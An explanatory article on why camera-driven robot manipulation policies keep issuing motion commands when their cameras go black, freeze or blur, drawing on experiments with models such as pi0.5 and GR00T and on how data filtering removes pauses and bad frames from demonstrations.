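# Why visuomotor robot policies act confidently instead of hedging or abstaining

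## What does a camera-driven policy output, and what would hedging or abstaining look like?

A visuomotor policy is a learned function that turns camera images, and often the robot's joint readings, into motor commands. Most factory robots instead replay a fixed sequence of positions that an engineer has taught them. *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (Kim, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes this method as brittle once the surroundings change. A visuomotor policy recomputes the motion from fresh images as the task goes on. *Physical AI*, a survey by Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), cites one that made espresso for 13 hours straight.

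Camera-driven policies usually output a definite motion even when the image is black or frozen, the scene is unlike any in the training data, or two different motions would both be reasonable. The robot then carries out that motion.

### One control cycle

Take a simulated arm that has to pick up an object and place it somewhere. Suh, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Blackout vs. Freeze*, give the settings for π0.5, a policy from the company Physical Intelligence, in a set of simulated household tasks called LIBERO. At the start of a cycle the policy receives one image from a camera facing the scene, one from a camera on the robot's wrist, and the written instruction. In most of their tests it also receives eight numbers for the state of the gripper: its position, its orientation and its two finger joints. (Robot readings of this kind go by the name of proprioception.)

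The policy returns ten actions at once, and each action is seven numbers. Three shift the gripper, three rotate it, and the last closes the fingers if it is positive and opens them if it is negative. The robot executes the first five actions at twenty per second, which takes a quarter of a second. Then the policy computes ten new actions from new images, and the five left over go unused. The cycle repeats until the simulator registers success or the episode runs out of time.

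A block of actions like this is called an action chunk. In a task where a real WidowX arm puts a block in a bowl, Suh and colleagues used chunks of sixteen actions and executed eight from each at nine per second, so almost 0.9 seconds passed between one set of images and the next. *rMuscle* (2026), a paper on making this loop more efficient, reports that a typical task in its evaluation takes 4 to 40 cycles.

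Designers choose how much of each chunk the robot executes. *What Makes a VLA Reactive?* (2026) distinguishes the prediction horizon, the number of actions the policy generates, from the execution horizon, the number the robot carries out before the policy runs again. A short execution horizon lets the robot respond sooner to a change, but it needs more computing and creates more joins between chunks that the policy generated independently. With a long one, Gao and colleagues note, the robot acts on increasingly old images. Low-level motor control may keep correcting the arm during this time, but only towards targets the chunk has already fixed.

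### How the policies learn

The standard training method is behaviour cloning. A person steers the robot through the task many times while software records the images and commands. Supervised learning then adjusts a neural network until its output for each recorded image resembles the person's command. For the block-in-bowl task, Suh and colleagues used 100 demonstrations, about forty minutes of recording.

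A vision-language-action model, or VLA, is a large policy that takes a written instruction along with images. Developers usually start with a network already trained on images and text, so it can associate the word "mug" with pictures of mugs before it trains on any robot data.

Policies also differ in how they produce the numbers. A regression policy outputs one chunk and is trained to minimise the distance between that chunk and the demonstrated one. A generative policy draws a chunk from a learned distribution. SmolVLA, a compact VLA, refines random noise in ten steps into a chunk of fifty actions (Keller, Bloße and colleagues, 2026, *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision–Language–Action Policies*). Different starting noise can give a different chunk for the same image. Some VLAs, such as RT-2 and OpenVLA, write their actions as tokens, much as a language model writes words, and software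 decodes the tokens into numbers. When demonstrations of the same scene show different actions, a regression policy can output something between them while a generative policy picks one, but either way the motors receive a single chunk.

### Why something always comes out

SmolVLA's chunk holds 350 numbers, all of them commands, and no value stands for "I do not know" or "this image is unreadable". Even to stay put, the policy must output particular numbers: zeros if the arm's commands are shifts, or the present joint angles if they are target positions. The network outputs those numbers only for inputs where training has made them the likely answer. *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2026) observes that a policy trained by the usual recipe emits an action chunk for every input, including an empty instruction.

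RT-2 is one near-exception because it has an extra output that ends the episode, but that output marks the end of a task, not a failure to interpret the scene.

Calling such a policy confident, then, means that the robot commits to a motion. A probability of success is a separate output that a designer has to add, and it may not measure what an onlooker would assume. Kim and colleagues added one on an electric-motor production line, where a robot pushes cables through holes in a circuit board with 0.3 to 0.6 millimetres to spare. One branch of their network outputs the motion and another outputs a success probability, and the robot goes on to the next step once that probability passes a threshold. To train the second branch, they labelled the last eight time steps (0.4 seconds) of each demonstration as success. The branch therefore estimates whether the cable is already in, not whether the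 next motion is a good one. The system failed on two of 324 insertions, both times because it signalled success before the cable was fully seated.

A model can also assign a high probability to a wrong answer. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, describe an image classifier that mislabels a photograph as a typewriter keyboard with 83% certainty. Calibration means that stated probabilities match the observed frequency of success, and a policy can lack it whether its motions are bold or timid.

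Giving a robot policy an "I do not know" output may not be enough to make it abstain. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) tested whether vision-language models, which can decline a request in plain language, do so when a robot's instructions are unclear or impossible. In 702 of its failures, GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, treated a doubtful object as visually confirmed and wrote a concrete plan for handling it. These models produce plans rather than motor commands, so the comparison is loose. Still, it suggests that the output format explains why a policy always produces some motion, but not why that motion is so rarely careful, which is most likely a result of training.

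### Four other things to do about a mug

Suppose a robot arm in a kitchen is told to put a mug in the sink. Sunlight reflected off a steel worktop washes out the right half of the mug in the scene camera's image, so the handle could be on that side or at the back. An ordinary policy still outputs a reach and a grasp aimed at one spot.

It could make a cautious motion, coming in slowly from above with its fingers wide enough to clear a handle on either side. This is hedging, because the motion limits the harm if the robot has misread the scene. *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety* (Tsai, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) recommends something similar when a robot cannot settle a physical fact, which is to keep to a constraint that is safe under all the remaining possibilities. Robots already slow down in practice, though often for other reasons. On the motor line, the arm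 drops to 70% of its normal speed when a person comes near the table and halts when someone enters the working area. A separate monitor with its own laser scanner triggers these changes based on where people are, not on any doubt about where the cable is.

The robot could instead hold still, which Jang and colleagues define as the arm staying within five centimetres of where it began, touching nothing and completing nothing. The five-centimetre allowance is generous, since an arm under a proper hold command moves a few millimetres at most. Holding still avoids breaking mugs, but it leaves the robot with the same washed-out picture until the sun moves.

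The arm could deal with the glare directly by swinging its wrist camera round to the bright side and looking again before it decides on a grasp. Tsai and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a desk lamp's cord may or may not run through the handle of a glass pitcher. They write that if the robot cannot see the cord's path, it should inspect the scene from another viewpoint or ask the user before it moves the lamp. *Vision in Action* (2025), which taught a two-armed robot to steer a head camera by copying how people look around, reports a success rate 45% better than with wrist cameras or a fixed chest camera. In *Learning to See While Learning to Act* (2026), a policy that moved its viewpoint as it worked out the action did better on tasks with hidden objects than policies with one fixed view or even several. Most systems trained by imitation cannot move their viewpoint to look for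 information, however, because their demonstrations did not record how people looked around.

The robot could also ask a person whether the handle is on the right. To do this, it needs an output channel outside the action chunk, a rule for when to ask, and someone close enough to hear.

Holding still and handing over to a person both count as abstaining, because the robot declines to carry out the task motion. Looking again falls somewhere between hedging and abstaining, because the arm moves but not towards the grasp. Matching the response to the problem matters more than labelling it. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026) argues that robots that detect their own uncertainty should not always stop, but should pick a strategy that resolves the problem they face. Each option also takes time, and whether it is worth the time depends on how serious a mistake would be.

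### Holding still can do harm

Of the four, holding still looks like the safe default, and it is safe when an empty gripper is over an empty table. If the gripper is holding a full saucepan, safety also depends on what the command does to the gripper. Jang and colleagues use two hold commands, both with zero arm motion. One opens the gripper, and the other leaves it as it was. In their experiment, the open version does no damage because it applies from the start of an episode, before the robot has picked anything up, but the same command halfway through a task would make the robot drop the pan.

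A robot that stops is still choosing a motion, and it can choose a bad one. Tsai and colleagues describe a test in which a Franka arm, a common research robot, carried water. A stop that ignored the liquid took 0.73 seconds, tilted the water by 22.3 degrees and spilled it. A stop that allowed for the liquid took 0.87 seconds and kept the tilt to 5.3 degrees. These results come from one trajectory on one fixed arm. Even after stopping, a robot that abandons a request while holding a full container still has to put the container down somewhere.

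Engineers have long distinguished several ways of stopping a machine. The machinery standard IEC 60204-1, as Gao and colleagues summarise it, defines three. Category 0 cuts the power at once, category 1 brings the machine to a controlled stop and then cuts the power, and category 2 makes a controlled stop and leaves the power on. Cutting the power may release a load, and on a legged robot the result may be worse. According to *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (2026), a humanoid cannot simply switch off in an emergency. It needs a dedicated fallback controller to keep its balance while it moves to a stable posture, and from some states that controller will fail.

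### Ambiguous, degraded and unfamiliar images

A camera image can cause problems for a policy in quite different ways, and the useful response depends on the problem. The mug example has covered only one so far.

An image is ambiguous when more than one interpretation fits it. For example, the instruction may mention "the mug" when two identical mugs are on the table. The image is already sharp, so a better camera would not help the robot identify the right mug, but asking the owner would.

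A degraded image is missing information about the scene, whether because of glare, a hand over the lens or a power cut that turns off the lights. Kim and colleagues found that reflections from the circuit board, occlusion and low resolution disrupted a conventional vision system on their production line. An image can also freeze. When a sensor or data link fails, the policy may keep receiving the last good frame, which looks normal but no longer shows the current scene.

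An unfamiliar image, which researchers call an out-of-distribution input, is one unlike anything in the training data. For example, a glass mug in plain view may be unfamiliar to a policy whose demonstrations used only china mugs, even though any person would recognize it.

The categories overlap. Glare on the mug removes information, which leaves two readings possible, and it is also unfamiliar if the demonstrators worked under soft laboratory lamps. An all-black frame is as degraded as an image can be, and it is also unfamiliar to a policy trained only on working cameras.

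Statisticians have an older distinction, between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, that divides cases differently from this one. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the world itself. In Hüllermeier and Waegeman's example, studying a fair coin more won't help anyone predict whether it will land heads or tails. Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the predictor doesn't know. Someone who knows no Swahili may be just as unsure whether "kichwa" means head or tail, but a dictionary would settle it. Keller and colleagues apply the distinction to robots. Aleatoric uncertainty arises when, for example, demonstrators solve a task in several valid ways, or when the outcome of a contact is a matter of chance. Epistemic uncertainty measures how poorly the training data support a situation.

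Roughly, ambiguity corresponds to uncertainty in the world (aleatoric) and unfamiliarity to uncertainty in the model (epistemic), but degraded images can involve both. *Uncertainty-Aware Gaussian Map for Vision-Language Navigation* (2026), a paper on robots that navigate by following directions in everyday language, classifies occlusion and sensor noise as aleatoric and missing views as epistemic. The half-hidden mug is both an occlusion and a missing view. Hüllermeier and Waegeman anticipated this problem by showing that two classes of data can overlap hopelessly when described by one measurement and separate cleanly when a second is added. Whether uncertainty counts as irreducible therefore depends on what the system can measure, including whether it has a second measurement such as a wrist camera's view.

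More data does not always reduce uncertainty, even when that uncertainty is called "epistemic". *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) argues that some ignorance remains however much more data is collected where the system operates, yet a single sample from somewhere else can resolve it. A thousand more pictures of the mug from the same dazzled camera might therefore not help.

Hüllermeier and Waegeman concede that the source of an agent's uncertainty may be irrelevant if the agent is forced to decide. The source matters when the agent can refuse, delay, or gather more information. A policy that can only output motion commands, and has learned only those for its task, is close to the forced agent. If it had the other options, the kind of uncertainty would start to matter, but it would not be a simple trigger for using them. Keller and colleagues stress that unfamiliarity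 does not imply failure. A policy may pick up its first glass mug without any trouble, and a robot that stopped for everything new would be idle much of the time.

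## What does a policy do when its camera goes black or freezes?

A robot with a black or frozen camera keeps moving but usually fails at the task. The most detailed evidence comes from Suh and colleagues, who disabled one camera at a time on two VLAs, π0.5 and NVIDIA's GR00T. They recorded whether each policy finished the task, what commands it sent, and what the arm hit or dropped.

The fault was either a blackout (an all-black image) or a freeze, and it affected only one of the two cameras. Some faults began at the start of the episode and others just after the gripper closed. The team also trained a second version of each model without proprioception, the robot's readings of its own position, to find out how much those readings make up for a lost camera view.

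With both cameras working, the π0.5 version with proprioception finished 93.1% of 450 simulated episodes. It finished 28.9% with the scene camera black and 13.1% with the wrist camera black. It did worse with frozen cameras, finishing 5.8% when the scene camera froze and 3.6% when the wrist camera froze. GR00T finished 51.6% with the scene camera black but none with the wrist camera frozen.

### Are smaller commands a sign of caution?

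A robot that stopped safely would also count as a failure, so the commands matter more here than the success rates. For one set of LIBERO tasks, Suh and colleagues measured the average size of the three numbers that shift the gripper. These are the results for faults from the start of an episode, with proprioception and 150 episodes per condition:

| Camera input | π0.5: success | π0.5: mean command | π0.5: episodes over a joint speed limit | GR00T: success | GR00T: mean command | GR00T: episodes over a joint speed limit |
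|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 95.3% | 0.76 | 0% | 99.3% | 0.80 | 0% |
| Scene black | 23.3% | 0.58 | 0% | 44.7% | 0.54 | 0% |
| Scene frozen | 2.7% | 0.71 | 85.3% | 7.3% | 0.67 | 60.0% |
| Wrist black | 21.3% | 0.67 | 0% | 8.0% | 0.53 | 3.3% |
| Wrist frozen | 0% | 0.65 | 38.0% | 0% | 0.58 | 82.0% |

A robot holding still would score zero for command size. Instead, π0.5's commands shrank by between 7% and 24%, and GR00T's by between 16% and 34%. (Each model has its own units, so the two columns of commands are not comparable with each other.)

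This is arguably caution. In the blackout rows, commands are smaller and hardly any joints exceed their speed limits, somewhat as people take shorter steps in a dark room. With its wrist camera black, π0.5 touched the wrong objects slightly less often than usual, in 1.4% of time steps against 2.0%. Suh and colleagues suggest that blackout may suppress movement and so limit unwanted contact.

But the average doesn't reliably show what the robot was doing. The measurement stops when the robot completes the task, while a failed episode runs to its limit of 220 steps, or eleven seconds. Failed episodes can include long stretches of hovering or fumbling, which would lower the average even if the robot approached the object as boldly as before.

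With normal images, the gripper closes around the time of the grasp and stays closed until the task is done. Under blackout, both models switched between closing and opening more often. With the wrist camera black and no proprioception, the gripper often closed right at the beginning, before the arm had reached anything. When the wrist camera went black after the gripper had closed, a careful robot would at least have kept holding the object, but the versions without proprioception dropped it in 28.7% of episodes (π0.5) and 42.7% (GR00T), compared with about 1% normally.

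Careful motion should be slow and smooth, so measuring jerk, which is how abruptly a robot's acceleration changes, can also help distinguish care from disorder. *Is Success All You Need?* (Higham, Izzo and colleagues, 2026) measured jerk in simulated runs that succeeded despite altered input. When the camera's viewpoint had moved, successful π0.5 runs on one task set took 22.5% longer, but jerk also rose by 24.1% and the gripper opened and closed 37.8% more. In one run the arm dropped a bowl and picked it up again, which still counted as a success. Noisy images raised jerk by 16.9% on the longest tasks with almost no change in duration. Altered lighting had little effect on jerk.

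A moved camera is a milder problem than a dead one, and not every model reacts as π0.5 did. VLANeXt, another VLA, succeeded about as often as π0.5 with the moved camera, but its jerk rose by only 3.2%. Still, π0.5's motion became both slower and rougher, which, like the erratic gripper, suggests disorder much more than caution. The smaller commands under blackout are most likely a by-product of that disorder.

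### Why a frozen image is worse than a black one

A frozen frame still looks normal, so the policy's commands go wrong only gradually. Suh and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between each command and the command at the same step of a matching normal run. It is 1 when the two commands point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. With the wrist camera frozen, the median similarity was 0.99 to 1.00 over the first 20 steps, which is one second. By steps 50 to 79 it had fallen to −0.10 for π0.5 and 0.07 for GR00T, in the versions with proprioception.

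The likely mechanism is simple. Suppose the stuck picture shows a bowl some way ahead of the gripper. The policy outputs a shift forward and the arm moves, but the next picture still shows the bowl ahead, so the policy outputs another shift forward. Nothing in the picture ever shows that the gripper has arrived. (Part of the drop in similarity also comes from the normal run, which by then has turned to lowering, grasping or lifting.)

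In simulation, an arm that kept moving like this ended up stretched out and pushing things around, as expected. With the scene camera frozen from the start, π0.5 brought a joint close to the end of its range in 85.3% of episodes. In 39.3%, it displaced an object it didn't need to touch, and in over a third, the contact force exceeded 100 newtons for at least five consecutive steps.

Which camera matters more depends on when the freeze happens. When the wrist camera froze only after the gripper had closed, π0.5 still finished 69.3% of episodes, presumably because a close view of the object matters less once it is gripped. It finished 6.7% when the scene camera froze at that point, since it still had to find where the object should go.

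When both cameras freeze, the policy has no current view. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ActFovea*, froze both cameras for π0, the predecessor of π0.5, and it completed 3.05% of 2,000 simulated episodes. They also built a monitor outside the policy that detects a freeze from the robot's own data, by checking whether the images change as the robot's movements say they should. The policy did not stop on its own. After the monitor detected the freeze, the robot carried out an average of 259.2 further actions with the monitor's stop rule off, and two with it on.

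### The same faults on a real arm

Suh and colleagues repeated the test with π0.5 on the WidowX arm, running ten block-in-bowl trials per condition. With proprioception, the robot succeeded in all ten trials when both cameras worked, nine when the scene camera was black and five when it was frozen. It failed all ten trials when the wrist camera was black and all ten when it was frozen.

The robot succeeded in nine out of ten trials, but in two of those successes the arm touched something other than the block, which never happened in the normal trials. The success rate alone does not reflect these contacts.

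In simulation, the frozen camera drove the arm towards the ends of its joints' range, but it did not do so reliably on the real arm. This may be because the simulated policies output shifts, which add up when repeated, while the WidowX policy outputs target joint positions, so repeating one leaves the arm where it is. The real controller also limits the size of each step and keeps the joints away from their stops. The team did not test these explanations, and ten trials per condition can't separate them.

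### What proprioception can replace

With the WidowX's scene camera black, the version of π0.5 without proprioception failed all ten trials, while the version with proprioception succeeded nine times. But a policy can't locate the block from readings of the robot's own position.

Suh and colleagues separated visual information about the robot from visual information about the objects by erasing one or the other from a single camera's simulated image, without changing the physical scene. When they hid the arm and the palm of the gripper from the scene camera, π0.5 succeeded in 18.7% of episodes without proprioception and 63.3% with it. When they hid the objects from the wrist camera, it succeeded in 2.7% with or without proprioception, even though the scene camera still showed every object. Proprioception can replace a view of the robot, but not a close view of the objects it has to grasp.

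Proprioception also steadies the gripper. When the wrist camera went black after the gripper closed, π0.5 dropped the object in 4.0% of episodes with proprioception, compared with 28.7% without it. In another test, the team blacked out both camera images in recorded moments from different stages of a task. With proprioception, π0.5's gripper commands stayed close to the normal ones for that stage. Without it, they shifted substantially. The arm's pose is apparently enough to indicate the stage of the task, and the policy outputs the usual command for that stage. This helps when the object is where it should be, but it also allows the policy to continue when it can't see anything.

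Relying more on these readings does not solve the problem. With the scene camera black, Suh and colleagues made the network weight them more heavily, and success fell from 24.7% to zero at the strongest setting. *When would Vision-Proprioception Policies Fail in Robotic Manipulation?* (2026) notes that some studies find clear gains from adding proprioception to vision, while others find little benefit or even harm.

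A policy can also succeed without seeing its target when the layout is familiar. In *LIBERO-VPro* (2026), a benchmark of faulty visual input, π0.5 succeeded in 97.2% of normal episodes and 93.4% of those in which a mask covered some or all of the target object. The paper attributes this to policies relying on learned spatial patterns and whatever else is visible, so the robot can reach for where the object usually is. Stopping whenever the target disappeared would therefore make the policy fail many episodes it could otherwise complete. Success fell much further with other faults, to 20.5% with outdated images and 22.7% with the loss of a camera view.

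### Blur, fog and dim light

Less extreme faults also change the commands immediately. Lee, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Adapting Vision-Language-Action Models to Unknown Visual Disruptions During Execution*, compared the leftover actions in each chunk with the start of the next chunk. Both cover the same moments, so they should roughly agree. When blur or fog began partway through a simulated task, the median gap between them rose from 0.172 to 0.442 for SmolVLA and from 0.309 to 0.485 for GR00T.

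A large gap between the old and new plans could mean either a bad motion or a sudden command to hold still, and the low success rates don't show which it was. Lee and colleagues then adjusted the policy during the task so that its new chunks stayed closer to the plan it had made before the fault. SmolVLA's average success under five kinds of blur and fog rose from 43.9% to 53.2%. On a real arm, with the room lights off or a mesh over the overhead camera, average task progress rose from 0.51 to 0.62 on a scale where 1 means finished. When the blur was there from the start, the policy had no good earlier plan to follow, and the method made almost no difference.

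*Agent-Centric Observation Adaptation for Robust Visual Control under Dynamic Perturbations* (Fang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) repairs the images instead. On two tasks with a real Piper arm, motion blur or dim light with added noise cut π0.5's success from 100% to 10% or less. A network that cleaned up each frame before the policy received it raised success to between 75% and 95%. Both remedies aim to complete the task despite the fault, which makes sense for passing fog, but neither gives the policy a way to abstain when the image can't be repaired.

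Degraded images can also make a policy less safe before it fails completely. In *ForesightSafety-VLA* (2026), a safety benchmark, the measured safety cost rose before the success rate had fully collapsed.

### Replacing the image, or training on black frames

Suh and colleagues tried two remedies. The first needs no retraining. A short check outside the policy detects any image that is entirely black or identical to the previous one, and replaces its embeddings (the network's internal representation of the image) with embeddings averaged over normal images.

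This raised π0.5's successes from 9 to 102 out of 150 when the scene camera was frozen from the start, and from 34 to 97 when the scene camera was black. It didn't help when the wrist camera was black, and it lowered successes when the wrist camera failed around the moment of the grasp, from 115 to 76 with a black image and from 103 to 71 with a frozen one.

With the scene camera black, the robot also displaced some other object twice as often, in 13.3% of episodes instead of 6.7%. Suh and colleagues suggest that the policy may treat the average as a valid view and act on it, although the average contains no information about the present scene. If so, the swap makes the robot act as boldly as it would with a working camera.

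The second remedy is blackout training, in which the team replaced one camera's image with a black frame in 20% of the training samples. For π0.5 with proprioception, this raised success from 22.0% to 94.0% with the scene camera black and from 20.7% to 73.3% with the wrist camera black. It also helped with frozen images, although the training samples included none. Success rose from 2.7% to 53.0% with the scene camera frozen and from zero to 30.0% with the wrist camera frozen.

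But training with a black scene camera did not help when the wrist camera failed. GR00T still failed almost every episode with a frozen wrist camera, whichever camera the team had blacked out in training. For π0.5 without proprioception, training with a black wrist camera made the joints exceed their speed limits less often when that camera froze, but raised contact with the wrong objects from 5.9% to 10.0% of time steps.

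To locate the improvement, the team copied parts of a blackout-trained π0.5 into an ordinary one. With the scene camera black, copying the part that combines the images with the instruction raised success from 22.7% to 90.0%, while copying the part that generates the motion raised it only to 26.0%. The training seems to have changed mainly how the network uses its remaining inputs.

Suh and colleagues kept the demonstrated action as the correct answer in every training sample with a black frame, so the network learned to respond to a black image with the usual reach or grasp instead of stopping.

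## Why do demonstrations teach a policy to move and rarely to stop?

Demonstrations contain almost no examples of a robot holding still because it cannot see properly. People record them to show how to do a task, so nearly every image is paired with a motion that advances the task. Engineers then delete many of the bad images. They also delete most of the remaining pauses, because policies trained on pauses tend to get stuck.

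### What the training loss rewards

A recording usually starts when the operator has a task and ends when the task is done. At 20 steps per second, a ten-second demonstration gives 200 pairs, each made up of an observation and the action that the operator commanded. Behaviour cloning searches for network settings θ that make this sum as small as possible:

Σᵢ ℓ(π_θ(oᵢ), aᵢ)

Here oᵢ is the observation at step i, aᵢ is the recorded action, π_θ(oᵢ) is the policy's output, and ℓ measures how far that output is from the recorded action. Generative policies use a different measure but are also trained on the recorded pairs.

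If no recording contains a black image, the policy's output for a black image doesn't affect the loss, so training never corrects it. If a black image does appear with a reach as its recorded action, as in the blackout training by Suh and colleagues, holding still increases the loss. Stopping lowers the loss only if the data contain bad images for which the recorded action is to hold still.

Demonstrations rarely show a robot stopping because its camera has failed, since an operator who can see the table directly has no reason to stop. Recordings in which the robot gave up are also unlikely to reach the training set. *VLA-OS* (2025), a study of planning in VLAs, replays the LIBERO demonstrations in the simulator and discards any that fail to complete the task. *Agentic-Teacher* (2026) uses computer programs to generate demonstrations and keeps only the successful runs as training data. If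 a robot stopped because of glare and never finished, either pipeline would discard the episode.

### How engineers remove stillness

*OpenVLA* (2024) reports that every demonstration in BridgeData V2, a large robot dataset, had an all-zero action recorded at its first step. A policy trained on the original data often predicted all zeros and froze. Deleting the first step of each demonstration eliminated most of the freezing.

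RT-2-X, a proprietary relative of RT-2, was trained on the same data without this cleaning, and the OpenVLA team could not retrain it. The model's most likely action was often all zeros, which meant holding still, so the team ran the second most likely action at every step instead. The robot performed much better this way.

The OpenVLA team removed no-op steps throughout the LIBERO recordings. *VLA-OS* follows the same procedure and defines a no-op as an action with almost no shift or rotation and no change in the gripper's state.

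More recent pipelines set numerical thresholds for idleness. *SCAP* (Lin, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) treats a step on a Franka arm as idle if every joint moves less than 0.0001 radians (about 0.006 degrees) and the gripper's width changes by less than 0.1 millimetres. It removes idle steps anywhere in a demonstration, however short the pause. Each remaining observation then gets the next remaining position as its target, so if the arm waited for two seconds in the original demonstration, it moves on without waiting in the edited one.

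Other thresholds are much looser. *Agentic-Teacher* keeps a frame if the gripper has moved more than 1 millimetre along any axis, rotated more than 0.003 radians about any axis, or moved a finger more than 0.1 millimetres. In *MemoryVLA* (2025), a filter that requires 1 centimetre of movement or 0.4 radians of rotation between frames cuts the average real-robot demonstration for general tasks from 575 steps to 84. Such a filter can delete slow, careful motion as well as stillness, because an arm that creeps towards a glass a few millimetres at a time would fall below the threshold.

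### Bad images go too

Some pipelines also remove images that might have taught a policy when to stop. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) prepared about 7,000 hours of human and robot demonstrations for *Physical Words*. Their filters check for black or nearly uniform frames, severe under- or overexposure, motion blur, and long periods in which no camera shows the hand and the relevant objects. The pipeline also checks for frozen motion and for trajectories with too many stationary steps.

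Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Foundation to Application*, started with about 90,000 hours of robot data and kept 50,000. Human annotators removed videos with blur, severe occlusion, dropped frames or camera views that did not line up. An automatic check discarded any episode in which the robot was almost still for more than 95% of the time. A vision-language model then divided the remaining videos into short labelled segments, and the team left out the ones labelled "idle". (The paper also removes jerky and misaligned recordings, so stillness and bad images account for only part of the 40,000 hours.)

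Suppose an operator did stop the arm when the lens fogged up. The image filter would remove the fogged frames and the motion filter would remove the pause, so the training data would lose this example of holding still when the image is bad.

Filtering is probably not the main reason such pairs are missing, though. Most bad frames come from recordings in which the operator carried on as usual, so leaving them in would have taught the policy to keep moving through fog and darkness.

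### Policies trained on pauses get stuck

*Diffusion Policy* (2023), which introduced the method of that name, describes idle actions as runs of identical positions or near-zero velocities that appear when a demonstration pauses. On real robots, policies trained with two earlier imitation methods, BC-RNN and IBC, often got stuck unless engineers had removed these actions from the training data.

If an operator pauses for two seconds above a cup while the software records 50 steps per second, the recording gains 100 almost identical images. In 99 of them the next action is to hold still, and in one it is to descend. A policy that outputs the most likely action for the current image will hold still. The image then stays the same, so the policy holds still again, and this can go on until the episode runs out of time.

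The operator started moving again because she had made a decision, which no camera recorded. A policy with memory could at least learn how long pauses usually last. *MoMaGen* (2025), which generates demonstrations for two-armed mobile robots, warns that segments without motion are especially harmful to policies with little memory. Of the two policies it trains, one uses two time steps and the other, π0, uses only the current one.

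A generative policy may stay stuck in practice, even though in theory about one draw in a hundred would be the descent, which should let it escape. *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (2026) compared four kinds of policy on a low-cost arm. A diffusion policy trained on the original recordings never started moving in 106 of 110 episodes. When the idle period at the start of each demonstration was removed and the training recipe kept the same, it failed to start in 15 of 150 episodes, nine of which were with only 12 demonstrations. The policy's own commands stayed within a few degrees of the starting pose, so the motors did not cause the failures.

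The same experiment also tested lighting, and the diffusion policy's stillness was not a useful response to a poor view. Without the trimming, the policy was sensitive to lighting, starting in 2 of 50 episodes in dim light and 16 of 50 in bright light. But it stayed still in the other 34 bright episodes, when it could see well. SmolVLA started about as often in dim light (32 of 50) as in bright light (36 of 50), and it succeeded more often in dim light (15 times against 10).

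Game-playing agents have the same problem. *Video PreTraining (VPT)* (2022) trained an agent to imitate human players, who neither pressed a key nor moved the mouse in 35% of time steps. The agent often did nothing in more than 95% of time steps. Removing inactive frames from the training data fixed this. In the final comparison, removing only runs of three or more inactive frames worked slightly better than removing every one.

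### How often idling accompanies failure

Chen, Brakel and colleagues (2025), in *Exploiting Policy Idling for Dexterous Manipulation*, measured how common idling is on difficult tasks. They trained policies for nine simulated two-armed tasks, such as placing a glass on a rack, using 214 to 616 human demonstrations per task. They counted a policy as idling when the robot's joints barely moved for a set number of steps.

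The main policy, trained with a form of regression, idled in 84.9% of its failed episodes. The figure was 90% on a real robot with a three-fingered hand that had to plug in a connector. A diffusion policy idled in 22.3% of its failures.

These percentages don't show that idling caused the failures. A robot that has already knocked the glass over may idle because nothing in its training data looks like the scene in front of it. The team's remedy offers a partial test. When their software detects idling, it moves the arms some of the way back towards their starting position and then lets the policy continue. In simulation, this raised success by an average of 4.4 percentage points over the main policy. That is a modest gain for a fault present in most failures, and it suggests that many of these robots were in trouble before they stopped. On the real connector task, lifting the arm by 5 centimetres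 raised the rate of full insertion by 15 to 35 points, so there the idling itself was probably a large part of the problem. (The team ran only 20 trials for each method.)

Chen and colleagues also tried the usual fix for idling. They filtered out very small actions and had the robot execute 40 steps from each chunk instead of 20. Idling then appeared in only 3.5% of failures, but overall performance often got worse, even after extensive tuning. They argue that small actions tend to occur at the hardest moments, such as just before a grasp or an insertion, so deleting them makes the policy less precise. The longer chunks may also have hurt performance, because the robot was reacting to older images. The experiment changed both at once, so it can't separate their effects.

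When the robot idled, the policy kept predicting the same ineffective action rather than switching between plans, even though the robot looked undecided. The team sampled actions from the policy and measured how much they varied. The average variance was 3.8 × 10⁻⁴ in idle states and about six times higher, 2.3 × 10⁻³, in other states.

The policy's actions varied least when the robot was stuck. If the spread of actions measures uncertainty, the policy's uncertainty was lowest then. But small movements tend to vary less than large ones, and the spread mainly reflects how much the demonstrated actions varied rather than how familiar the scene is. The low variance is therefore good evidence that the policy was not wavering between different actions, but only weak evidence that the scene resembled its training data.

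Policies generally keep moving when the input is unfamiliar, but the connector task suggests that unfamiliarity can also stop a robot. The training data came from an expert policy in simulation and contained no pauses, yet the real robot still idled. Chen and colleagues attribute this to differences between simulation and reality, and to small differences in position that the policy could not distinguish. The idling fell well short of useful abstention, since the robot did not ask for help or look again, and a blind 5-centimetre nudge was often enough for it to finish the task.

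### Cars that stop and stay stopped

In *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019) described a similar fault in self-driving cars years earlier. They trained a network to imitate a programmed driver in a simulated town. Unlike most robot-arm demonstrations, these recordings contained plenty of stops with a visible cause, such as a pedestrian less than five metres away or a car too close ahead.

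The network received a camera image, a navigation command and the car's speed. In the recordings, a stationary car is almost always still stationary a moment later. The network can therefore predict "no throttle" from a speed of zero, without detecting the red light that explains the stop. If the car stops for any reason while the network is driving, the zero speed leads the network to predict no throttle, which keeps the car stopped. Codevilla and colleagues call this the inertia problem.

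An episode counted as an inertia failure if the car stayed still, without trying to use the throttle, for at least eight seconds before time ran out. The share of such failures rose with more training data. More recordings of the same kind contained more examples of stopped cars staying stopped, which apparently strengthened the shortcut.

As a remedy, they also made the network predict the car's speed from the image, so that it would learn visual cues for when to stop and go. In a new town with new weather and no traffic, success rose from 66% to 90%. In moderate traffic it rose only from 54% to 56%, and some cars still got stuck. *Addressing Limitations of State-Aware Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2023) later trained a network explicitly on when to stop and go, which reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. According to that paper, a stuck car can start again when other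 vehicles move, because the scene has changed. The view doesn't change for a car stuck on an empty road or an arm paused over a cup.

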